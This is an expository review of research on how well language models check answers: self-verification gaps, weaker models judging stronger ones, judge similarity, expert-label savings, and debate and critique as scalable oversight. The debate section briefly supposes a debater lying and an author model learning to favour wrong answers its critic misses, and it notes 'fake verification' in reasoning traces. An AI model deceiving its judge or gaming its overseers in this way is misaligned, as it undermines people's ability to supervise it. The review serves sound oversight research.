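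Accuracy rose in the meantime. For the two smaller models it rose by more than the gap had predicted after the first round, but only because they had learned to write answers in the format the test requires. The answers also became less varied, and after several rounds a large batch of samples was less likely to contain a right answer than before. Song and colleagues suspect that the models can't recognise right answers they rarely give, and so train themselves to stop giving them.

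Training had already taught the models to avoid the errors the check could detect, so a second check of the same kind had few left to remove. The vanished gap therefore doesn't mean that the models had become bad checkers. The loss of variety would also shrink the gap, since a check can't improve on answers that are all the same.

More recent work on models that supervise themselves has also found limits. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving* (2026) uses Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which people either always lie or always tell the truth. Large models did well on these puzzles when they criticised and revised answers over several turns, and a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters nearly matched the results of training on the true answers. But the gains were modest on ordinary reasoning benchmarks.

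### Reasoning models gain less

Lu and colleagues compared 21 models that had been through instruction or reasoning training, on nine sets of problems ranging from arithmetic to general knowledge. Self-checking gave a smaller verifier gain than checking by any other kind of partner, and better solvers got no more out of it than worse ones. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families improved somewhat. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models gained next to nothing. (These DeepSeek models are small Qwen models that learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1, not R1 itself, and none of the 21 is close to today's frontier.)

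A model that is nearly always right has little to gain from checking its answers, so some of this is unavoidable. But the better solvers also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Qwen models before and after reasoning training. Solving accuracy rose by 8.2% on average for Qwen2.5 and by 35.4% for Qwen3. Both families became less likely to reject their own right answers and more likely to accept their own wrong ones, and they gained less from self-checking.

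The models were marking different mistakes before and after training, so the results don't show that the training damaged their judgement. Training removes the easy mistakes, and those that remain are more likely to get past a check by the same model. The trained models also did better than before at checking answers from other model families, which a general loss of checking skill would not explain.

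### A cliff that is also a gain

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two newer models on 86 problems from AIME, an American school competition in which every answer is a whole number. Each model produced eight answers per problem and then chose among them. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one on only 41.9%. Jain calls this 12.8-point shortfall a "cliff" and a structural ceiling on how far a model can improve itself.

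The same figures contain a gain. Jain reports that the model recovered 36% of its headroom. If headroom means the distance from a single random answer to a perfect choice among the eight, and x is the accuracy of a single answer, then

(41.9 − x) ÷ (54.7 − x) = 0.36, which gives x ≈ 34.7.

Of the 86 problems, 47 had a right answer among the eight the model generated. The model picked a right answer on 36 of these, and a random pick would have found about 30. A single answer was right about 35% of the time, and letting the model choose added about seven points. Measured as an improvement, this is a fairly large positive self-gap. But both the gain of six problems over a random pick and the shortfall of eleven from the best possible choice are too small to support much of a conclusion.

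The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43%. Jain argues that the cliff widens with ability, since the stronger of the two models had the larger shortfall, but two models can't establish a trend. A shortfall can also widen because a better generator produces right answers to more problems, which gives the checker more chances to miss one.

An accuracy of 35% is oddly low for this model. On Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard, it scores 95.6% on 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, using nearly 29,000 tokens per test. Jain probably allowed the model much less reasoning, or used harder problems. Self-checking could add at most 4.4 points to a score of 95.6%, so how much a model can gain from it depends a lot on how long the model first worked on its answers.

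### Recognising a fact someone else supplies

Song and colleagues expected self-checking to fail on trivia, because recognising the right answer seems to take the same knowledge as producing it. They tested this on 3,610 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly. Self-checking raised its accuracy by at most 0.28 points, and no model gained as much as one point.

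Davidson and colleagues found a large difference between producing and recognising facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the training data. The models consistently learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

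The pattern also appears in frontier models. GPT 5.4 got 50% right when asked for the final scores of NBA games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score instead, it accepted the true one 80% of the time and rejected an altered one 88% of the time. If two friends disagree about a score and one of them is right, those rates mean the model would accept only the correct score in 70% of cases, only the wrong one in 2.4%, and both or neither in the rest.

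These results are consistent with the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions because the candidate answers come from different sources. In the dispute between friends, someone else supplies the right score. A model that checks its own guesses can recognise the right score only if it happens to produce it. Its wrong guesses are also answers it already rated as likely, unlike an altered score, which is just a wrong number. A model may therefore be quite good at judging other people's suggestions and still gain nothing from judging its own.

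Models also make mistakes when they check answers. After Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too. On the real-world facts, more reasoning left overall verification performance about the same and made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

### When checking is less accurate than solving

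A 2026 workshop paper, *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, reports that models are often less accurate at verifying solutions than at solving the same tasks, across multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in solutions that were nearly correct. Explicit marking criteria improved their accuracy.

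This result should not be classed as self-checking. Testing for small errors in nearly correct solutions normally means planting the errors, so at least part of the result probably concerns solutions that the models did not write. A model can struggle to check those solutions and still filter its own answers usefully, or the reverse.

In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took maths problems with correct solutions and broke the reasoning while keeping a valid final answer. They removed or shuffled steps, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a premise from the question. Nine reasoning models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, each solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but the share of broken solutions they marked down ranged from 25.2% for GPT o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. When the final answer was also wrong, every model caught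 at least 97.4% of the broken solutions.

People showed a smaller drop, though on an easier set. The 195 online participants had a success rate of 80.8% at solving problems and 74.5% at spotting the broken solutions.

The models' written reasoning suggests a cause. They often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched, and approved the solution. In one case, GPT 6 Astra credited a student with valid reasoning about an equation the student had never written. Sun and colleagues classified this reasoning with another model, which agreed with human labels only 74% of the time, so the counts are rough. The researchers also found more direct evidence in open models. When they replaced the internal representation of the valid answer with that of an invalid one, a substantial share of the verdicts flipped.

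Checking an answer by solving the problem again works well on wrong answers from other sources, provided the checker can solve the problem. On a model's own answers, it works much like a vote among the model's attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer the other 40%. It checks each answer by solving the problem again and accepts the answer if the two match. It accepts a right answer in 36% of trials (0.6 × 0.6) and a wrong one in 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so 69% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, only 16% of the accepted answers are right. The check therefore raises accuracy when the model is usually right, but lowers it when the model usually makes the same mistake.

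### Two reasons for a small self-gap

A strong model may gain little from checking its own answers partly because it has the same blind spots when it checks as when it answers. If a false belief or a misread question led it to a wrong answer, for example, that problem is still there during the check. The favourite mistake in the last example is one such blind spot.

Unless other models have checked the same work, a model's low rejection rate on its own errors doesn't show whether it has a blind spot or the errors are hard to detect. On the proofs in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at rejecting errors in its own solutions than in any other model's, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors. Either the two models share some blind spots, or Gemini's errors are hard to detect.

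The other reason is that the model may have already checked its answer before submitting it. Suppose a model's first drafts are right on 60 problems out of 100. While still reasoning, it rereads each draft and finds and fixes half of the 40 wrong ones, so it submits 80 right answers. If researchers then ask it to check again in the same way, it misses the same 20 errors, and the self-gap is zero. A second model with the same abilities submits its first drafts. A separate check then accepts all 60 right answers and 20 of the wrong ones, which raises accuracy from 60% to 75% among the accepted answers, a self-gap of 15 points. Since both models are equally good at checking, a self-gap of zero doesn't prove that a model checks poorly.

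Lu and colleagues favour this second explanation for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. They searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's. Such phrases appeared in 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which do gain from a separate check.

The difference is striking, but the method is crude. The list of phrases includes "mistake" and "I made", which can appear in an ordinary word problem, and the search doesn't show whether a check changed anything. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier analyses in which most of these spontaneous checks were "fake verification", text that reads like a check but has little effect on the final answer. The families also differ in many ways other than how often they write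 "wait".

Both explanations can be true of the same model, because any errors left after a real check are ones that the check can't detect. The explanations differ in what a zero gap implies about other answers. A model that has already used its checking ability should still be good at catching mistakes in answers it hasn't checked. The models in the study by Sun and colleagues fit this description. They catch nearly every solution with a wrong answer, but their own error rate on the original problems is at most 5.3%, so a self-check could improve their results very little there.

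A better test would give a model drafts that it has not yet checked. Chen and colleagues came close to this by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the beginnings of solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, then asking Qwen2.5-7B to continue from there. Ordinary training to solve problems made the model only slightly better at recovering from the mistakes, so for this small, older model at least, learning to solve problems did not improve checking much.

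### Training a model to check

Chen and colleagues also trained models only to check answers. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 models on the same maths problems. One version was rewarded for solving the problems, and the other for accurately labelling its own solutions as correct or incorrect, with equal numbers of each in every batch. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six maths benchmarks and on a separate test of checking, which used solutions from a DeepSeek model.

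| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to check | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve | Checking, after training to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Training models to check answers improved their checking at every size, and they became about as good at solving as models trained directly to solve. Chen and colleagues stress that training to solve, by contrast, did little for checking, but this holds only for the two smaller models. The 7B model's checking improved by 4.4 points when it was trained to solve, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained when trained to check. The study tested no larger models, so whether the asymmetry exists in large models is an open question.

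The models trained to check answers also used less text to solve problems. The 7B version averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 for the version trained to solve. Chen and colleagues think the model trained to check does so when it needs to and skips the fake checks. A simpler possibility is that a model often has to solve a problem to check an answer to it, as Sun and colleagues observed, so rewarding it for checking also trains it to solve.

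The training carried over slightly to checking the models' own answers. Chen and colleagues had the 1.5B model answer each question 32 times and combined a majority vote with the model's own verdicts. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, adding the verdicts lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% for the version trained to solve and raised it from 55.2% to 56.4% for the version trained to check. So whether a self-gap is positive or negative can depend on whether the model was trained to check. The gain still depended on outside reference solutions, because the training rewards came from comparing answers with them.

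### What a self-gap can say about debate

Self-checking is relevant to the critic's half of debate, but a critic has a different job from a model that marks its own work.

In most of these experiments, nothing rewards the model for finding an error. The models that Song and colleagues tested gave their own answers ten out of ten more often than any other mark. Debate training pushes a critic to search for flaws. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that such training can matter a lot, at least for small models, so the self-gap of a model without it probably understates what a trained critic could find. However, the critic's reward comes from the judge's verdicts rather than from reference solutions, which is a weakness of this training.

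Self-checking and debate also involve different errors. A model that checks its own answers is looking for honest mistakes, while a debater may also lie. If a debater knows its answer is false, a critic that is a copy of the same model probably knows it too, so a blind spot that hides honest mistakes doesn't hide the lie. Honest mistakes are harder for two copies to catch, because both may believe the wrong answer, and then neither will object to it.

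A positive self-gap can also make the critic's task look easier than it is. The wrong answers in these experiments are ordinary samples, not selected for being hard to refute. An author model rewarded in training for winning debates would learn to prefer the wrong answers its critic tends to miss. The critic also has to say what is wrong, whereas most self-checkers only give a verdict or a score.

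None of these experiments includes a weaker judge, so GPT-5.4-mini's seven-point gain on Jain's problems would have been the same regardless of how much mathematics a debate judge knew.

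## What happens when a weaker model judges a stronger one?

A weaker judge's accuracy on a strong model's answers can be evidence that the judge is better at marking answers than at solving the problems itself, or that its verdicts improve on what the strong model achieves alone. People call both a generator-verifier gap, but a judge can have a large gap in the first sense without improving on the strong model's results.

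### Two baselines for the same judge

Suppose a strong model solves 80 out of 100 problems, and a weaker judge would solve 30 on its own. The judge grades the strong model's answers. The table shows three possible outcomes.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of the verdicts | Accuracy minus the judge's own solving rate | Verifier gain over the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
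| 90% | 50% | 82% | +52 | +7.8 |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | +44 | 0 |
| 85% | 95% | 69% | +39 | −1.8 |

In the middle row, the judge's verdicts are right 74% of the time, far more often than its own solutions would be. But it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the answers it accepts are no more likely to be correct than the ones it received. In the last row, the accepted answers are slightly less likely to be correct than the ones it received.

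When most of the strong model's answers are right, a judge can easily beat its own solving rate. A judge that accepted every answer unread would match the strong model's 80% accuracy, 50 points above its own solving rate of 30%. The strong model's accuracy is therefore the more useful baseline for a supervisor who wants to know what the judge adds.

Even when the verifier gain is positive, the judge helps only if the strong model can try again after a rejection. Without another attempt, the judge in the top row reduces the number of right answers from 80 to 72. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case from software engineering, in which an AI agent that made one attempt at each task succeeded on 32.5% of them. Discarding every attempt that a language model rated below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%.

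Song and colleagues paired base models from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families in every combination and measured the improvement over the generator's accuracy. With the other model held fixed, the improvement grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. Using a small model to check a large one would save computing power, but such pairs did not reliably produce a positive gap.

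They say the decline occurs because larger generators make errors that are harder to detect. But larger generators also leave fewer errors to remove, and the grid of results can't separate the two effects.

Jain compared outside verifiers with another baseline, the model's own choice among its eight answers to each competition problem. A stronger verifier from another model family improved on that choice by 3.5 points, and a weaker one did 2.3 points worse. Jain concludes that an outside verifier helps only when it is at least as capable as the generator.

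With 86 problems, those differences amount to three problems gained and two lost, which is very little evidence. The baseline is also high, because GPT-5.4-mini's own choice added about seven points to its accuracy. A verifier that did 2.3 points worse would still add almost five. Jain's result therefore shows only that the generator might have done as well without the weaker verifier, not that the verifier was useless.

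### Errors that are harder to catch

Zhou and colleagues directly measured how often models rejected wrong answers, so the number of errors could not distort the comparison. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each of the 15 models answered problems in maths, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and marked the answers of all 15.

Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, while weak models fail on easy ones too. A simple comparison of their wrong answers might therefore mistake the effect of harder problems for the effect of subtler errors. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues kept only the problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, then randomly picked one wrong answer per generator for each problem. They repeated the selection eight times and averaged the results. To measure how often right answers were accepted, they did the same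 with problems that every generator had solved at least once.

Verifiers tend to accept nearly all of a strong model's answers, whether right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers similarly rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the generator was stronger, and the pattern appeared in all three subjects. Most verifiers accepted more than 70% of right answers, and the share approached 100% for the strongest generators.

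Their examples suggest that a strong generator's mistakes are harder to catch because it may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later in the solution looks odd. A weak generator is more likely to contradict itself, which a verifier can notice without understanding the problem well.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) found a similar pattern with three language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to give the justifications that were least helpful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because of their wrong answers. The study compared models across whole benchmarks, so the strong models' errors probably came from harder questions. This difference in difficulty may not matter much, because Zhou and colleagues found no clear relationship between problem difficulty and the share of wrong answers that verifiers rejected.

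Verifiers did, however, reject right answers more often on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results, as the models in Sun and colleagues' study did. When a verifier's own solution is wrong, it may reject a right answer that differs from it. A weak judge can therefore both pass subtle errors and reject right answers to problems it can't solve.

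A somewhat better judge doesn't necessarily fix this. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own solving ability. On hard maths problems, where only 10–30% of all the models' attempts succeeded, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers. GPT-4o's advantage shrank as the generators got stronger, because both verifiers missed more errors. In verbal reasoning, with the strongest of the three generators in this comparison, both rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

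All of these models are now old, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current judges. The direction of the effect is more likely to hold for them, since it appears across so many pairs.

### How much of the decline is leniency?

A weaker judge might accept more of a strong model's errors because it can't tell them from right answers, or because it is more lenient towards everything the strong model writes. A supervisor can correct for leniency by setting a higher standard, but the first problem needs a different remedy.

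Iyengar found evidence for both. In programming, the checker can be a fixed set of tests, and a more thorough set can reveal which of the programs that passed are wrong. On the HumanEval programming benchmark, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Every model faced the same tests, so this effect doesn't depend on a judge being impressed by good writing.

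The results for reward models, which give each answer a score, were different. Iyengar tested 19 of them on maths answers from two Llama-3.1 models. With the same threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 passed more of the 70B model's wrong answers than of the 8B model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did so, about what chance would produce. The reward models had given higher scores to the larger model's answers, both right and wrong.

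Leniency could also explain much of the fall in the rejection rate for wrong answers from 68% to 17%. Suppose Qwen2.5-72B accepted 85% of Llama-3.1-8B's right answers and 98% of Qwen3-32B's, which are invented rates that fit the general pattern. If its verdicts come from an underlying score that is normally distributed, it would score a random right answer above a random wrong one about 86% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 78% for Qwen3-32B. This is a much smaller decline than the one in the rejection rates.

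Iyengar needed answers labeled right or wrong to set the separate thresholds. A supervisor who relies on a weak judge because the strong model's work is hard to check may have few or no such labels.

### How many labels a weak judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how far a model judge can reduce the need for expert labels. In its setup, an evaluator wants to know how often a new model is right. Experts can mark a small random sample of its answers at high cost, while the judge can mark any number for almost nothing.

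A weaker judge's marks alone can rank stronger models in reverse order. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no, and the judge marks an answer right when it matches its own. Suppose also that several new models answer correctly every question the judge gets right, and some that it gets wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers wrong because they differ from its own, so the more questions a model gets right, the lower its score.

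The evaluator can use the experts' marks to estimate the judge's bias and remove it:

corrected score = judge's average mark on the other answers + average of (expert's mark − judge's mark) on the sample.

This estimate is right on average, but the correction adds noise unless the judge's marks closely follow the experts'. Write ρ for the correlation between the two. Dorner and colleagues prove that the best possible correction, which weights the judge's marks according to how informative they are, reduces the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most

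1 ÷ (1 − ρ²).

The main theorem applies when the judge's verdicts are at least 50% accurate but no more accurate than the model's answers. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most a factor of two. An evaluator who would have needed 1,000 expert labels without the judge still needs at least 500, however many answers the judge marks.

An example shows where the limit comes from. A model is right on 90 of 100 answers, and the judge marks ten of the 100 incorrectly. The judge is most useful if it catches all ten wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of right ones. Even then, half of its rejections are false. This makes ρ² about 0.44, so the judge saves a factor of 1.8.

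Most judges would save much less. For right-or-wrong marks, the correlation depends on the same quantities as verifier gain:

ρ² = p × (1 − p) × J² ÷ (a × (1 − a)),

where p is the model's accuracy, a is the share of answers the judge accepts, and J is Youden's J. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a J of zero and saves no labels. If a judge accepts 98% of right answers and rejects 17% of wrong ones, and the model is right 90% of the time, J is 0.15 and the judge saves about 6% of the labels.

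Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The possible saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator samples questions at random and wants an unbiased estimate. More selective sampling might do somewhat better. The most important assumption is that the judge is no more accurate at marking than the model is at answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for this kind of correction rises from two to four. A weak judge could therefore save many labels on tasks where marking is much easier than answering.

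The theorem also concerns a model's average score, not the choice between individual answers. In the first worked example, the verifier raised accuracy from 60% to 73%, but it would save only a fifth of the labels needed to measure that generator's accuracy.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini consistently overestimated how often Claude 4 Opus beat its rival. Three methods that used labels on 10% of the data corrected the bias, but their 90% confidence intervals were still 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, which is too wide to separate two models of nearly equal quality.

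### A weaker judge or a similar one

Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same line of models, so the judge may have missed so many errors because it tends to make the same ones, as well as because it was too weak to find them.

Lu and colleagues found that verifiers from a different family brought larger gains than verifiers from the generator's own family. They also measured how similar 12 models' written solutions were by converting the text into numbers that represent its meaning. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's. Across the 108 pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

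Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's results over all the generators from other families, both strong and weak, so their cross-family results don't isolate the case of a weaker model judging a stronger one. A strong verifier's own family contains other strong models, while the other families may contain many weaker ones, which make more errors that are also easier to catch. Some of the advantage of pairing models from different families may come from this difference in ability. The study supports choosing a judge that reasons differently from the generator, but it doesn't show that a weak judge from another family would be good enough.

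Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, based their measure of similarity on the models' choices in multiple-choice tests:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two models agree when they pick the same option, even if it is wrong. Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right on 80% of ten-option questions would agree on about 64% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.44. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities the models assign to each option.

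Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

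A judge may accept more answers that resemble its own partly because it finds the right ones easier to recognise. In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, but only 85% of the correct steps in GPT-5's. The finding by Lu and colleagues on wrong answers is therefore the better evidence that similarity makes judges miss errors.

Similarity between models may become a bigger problem as they improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate models' mistakes were more alike than their accuracy alone would explain. The researchers don't know why, and the result is only a correlation. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from another company will provide less protection against shared mistakes.

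A majority vote rejects a wrong answer only if most of the judges recognise the error, so adding judges who share mistakes helps little and can make matters worse. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B's answers to MATH-500 problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one randomly chosen verdict with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On the science questions of GPQA, the same change reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

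An experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests that a weaker model can still contribute knowledge that a stronger one lacks. They trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion. They then looked at questions that the small model got right and the large model got wrong even when trained on the true answers. When trained on the small model's labels instead, the large model got 42% of these questions right. Some of this may be luck, since any two training runs produce somewhat different mistakes.

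### Varying the verifier's strength in newer models

*Trust but Verify* (2026) tested pairs of recent models with different abilities. One model, the prover, answers a question, and the other, the verifier, challenges it over several rounds. The method then uses the exchange to label each answer trusted or doubtful. If the verifier is effective, the trusted answers should be right more often than the doubtful ones.

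The table shows the difference in percentage points between the accuracy of trusted and doubted answers. HLE is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

| Test | Prover | Verifier | Trusted minus doubted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +27.9 |
| HLE | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | about +4 |
| HLE | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | −7.1 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5-pro | +17.3 |
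| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash-Lite | +6.6 |

When Haiku 4.5 was the verifier, the answers it trusted were less accurate than the ones it doubted. According to the study, this was because Haiku could challenge only what it partly understood and accepted what it couldn't assess at all. Such a judge is worse than none because it favors the less accurate answers.

The GPQA rows isolate the effect of the verifier's strength because the prover is the same in both, whereas in the HLE rows the prover changes along with the verifier. On GPQA, the trusted answers were right 97.3% of the time with either verifier. Of the doubted answers, 90.7% were right with Flash-Lite and 80.0% with GPT-5.5-pro, the stronger verifier, so a smaller share of GPT-5.5-pro's doubts were false alarms. It also questioned the prover for an average of 14.3 rounds, compared with 1.9 for Flash-Lite.

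The results show that a conversation with a stronger model is not always enough to make a weak verifier useful. Because these verifiers could ask questions and receive replies, the results don't measure how well they would judge unaided.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tries to predict how differences in ability affect supervision. It models supervision as a game between two unequal players, each with a rating like those used in chess, and estimates the chance that supervision succeeds with the best number of intermediate supervisors. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimate was 51.7% for a debate game and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other games, including one about finding hidden flaws in code. The estimates were lower still for stronger systems.

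### How much help a debate judge needs

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for answers that a judge can't assess alone. A judge's low accuracy without help therefore shows how much the critic has to contribute, but doesn't refute the proposal.

If a judge accepts almost every right answer and rejects 17% of wrong ones, its rejection rates for wrong and right answers differ by at most 17 percentage points. The critic in the earlier debate example finds a real flaw in 80% of wrong answers. With that critic, the judge can widen this gap only if it accepts real flaws at least 21 percentage points more often than false objections.

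The more careful judge in that example passes easily, with a difference of 48 points. The gullible judge reaches only 8 points, less than it does alone. Better incentives for the critic might help a gullible judge. Elasky and colleagues, for instance, told the critic it would lose if it disagreed with an answer the judge marked correct. But this discourages false objections only if the judge is likely to recognize them as false.

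The careful judge and the gullible one could be equally accurate when they mark answers alone, so we can't tell from that accuracy which of them a critic would help.

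## Does detecting a wrong answer mean being able to show what is wrong?

A judge who can't assess an answer alone has to rely on what the critic says about it. But a critic may be good at telling wrong answers from right ones without being able to give reasons the judge can check. Most measurements of verification don't show whether it can, because they score only the verdict.

### A verdict and a reason

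Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI tested the two abilities separately in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One task was 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the model receives a formula made of clauses such as "not g, or f, or a" and has to set every letter to true or false so that all the clauses hold. A clause holds if at least one of its three parts is true. In their example, a model set nine letters, including a = false, f = false and g = true.

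A discriminator gives this answer a single number, such as a 95% probability that it contains an error. A critique instead identifies a clause that fails, here "not g, or f, or a". Anyone can check this, because g is true, which makes "not g" false, and f and a are also false. The checker needs only three of the nine values and doesn't have to know how to solve the puzzle.

Discrimination means telling right answers from wrong ones, without having to say what is wrong. An actionable critique states a flaw specifically enough for someone else to check it or repair the answer. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) similarly defines a critique as a claim plus a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failing test, that lets a verifier evaluate the claim. Under this definition, a critique is valid if a particular verifier, working within a fixed budget, upholds it.

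Whether a critique is actionable depends on who has to check it. An algebraist may be able to check the claim "Lemma 4 fails for non-commutative rings", but most people would have to take it on trust. The same definition also lets a critic object that an answer skips steps and can't be checked within the budget. A critic that suspects an error but can't find it can then at least point to the gap where it might be.

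### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models to answer questions, to say whether an answer has a flaw, and to write critiques. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They also used a few artificial tasks, including 3-SAT, for which a program could check both answers and critiques.

To compare the three abilities, they measured how much each one improves the choice between two answers:

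- Generation: the model writes one answer, and that is the result.
- Discrimination: the model writes two answers, and the result is the one its discriminator rates as less likely to be flawed.
- Critique: the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person or program checks the critiques, and the result is the answer with the less serious valid flaw.

Subtracting the scores gives three gaps. Discrimination minus generation is what the model could gain by using its own judgement without explaining it. Critique minus generation is what people could gain by checking the model's critiques. Discrimination minus critique, the discriminator-critique gap, estimates how much better the model is at detecting wrong answers than at showing what is wrong with them.

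Selecting an answer by either method worked better than taking a single answer, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. The better method depended on the task.

| Task | What a critique has to name | Better at choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Any flaw in the summary | Discrimination |
| 3-SAT | A clause that fails | Discrimination |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Critique |
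| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and its right answer | Critique |

The discriminator-critique gap on summarisation was about the same for small and large models. Giving people eight critiques of each answer instead of one helped, but critique still seemed to fall short of discrimination. Saunders and colleagues suggest that even large models have relevant knowledge that they don't express as critiques. These models date from 2022 and were trained only to imitate human examples, so we can infer little about current models from the size of the gap.

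### Why a discriminator can do better

A discriminator can predict that an answer is flawed from clues that don't show what the flaw is. Saunders and colleagues suggest that theirs may have recognised the writing styles of particular people who wrote summaries, and learned that some of them made more mistakes. Telling the judge that a summary reads like the work of a careless author wouldn't help much, and an author could easily change style.

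Some good judgements are also hard to put into words. People can see at once that a photograph shows a cat and not a dog, but may struggle to explain how they know.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found something similar inside language models. When researchers inserted an error into a model's reasoning, the model could still give the right final answer without mentioning the error. Its internal activations also differed in a simple, consistent way between runs with and without the error, so the model had information about the error that didn't appear in its text.

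The effect almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. An 8-billion-parameter model recovered from its own faulty reasoning 1.9% of the time on school maths problems, and the rate was below 1% in every other case. Perhaps an inserted error stands out because the model wouldn't have written it. The effect is therefore weak evidence that models silently notice most of their own errors.

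### Why a critic can do better

The experiment gave critics an advantage that discriminators didn't have, because someone checked each critique before it counted. A critic could guess.

Suppose one of two answers is right and the other is wrong. The critic attacks both, and finds a real flaw in a share h of wrong answers. The checker throws out every false critique, so the right answer wins whenever the critic finds the real flaw. Otherwise the choice is a coin toss:

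share of right choices = h + (1 − h) ÷ 2 = (1 + h) ÷ 2.

If h is 40%, the critic's method picks the right answer 70% of the time. The critic may still be unable to tell which answer is wrong, since it criticizes both with equal confidence. A discriminator that couldn't tell which was wrong would pick the right answer only half the time.

Guessing works best when there are few possible critiques. In a reading comprehension example from Saunders and colleagues, the answer covers two multiple-choice questions with four options each. Only six critiques are possible, so if one of the two answers is wrong, a random critique has a one in six chance of being right.

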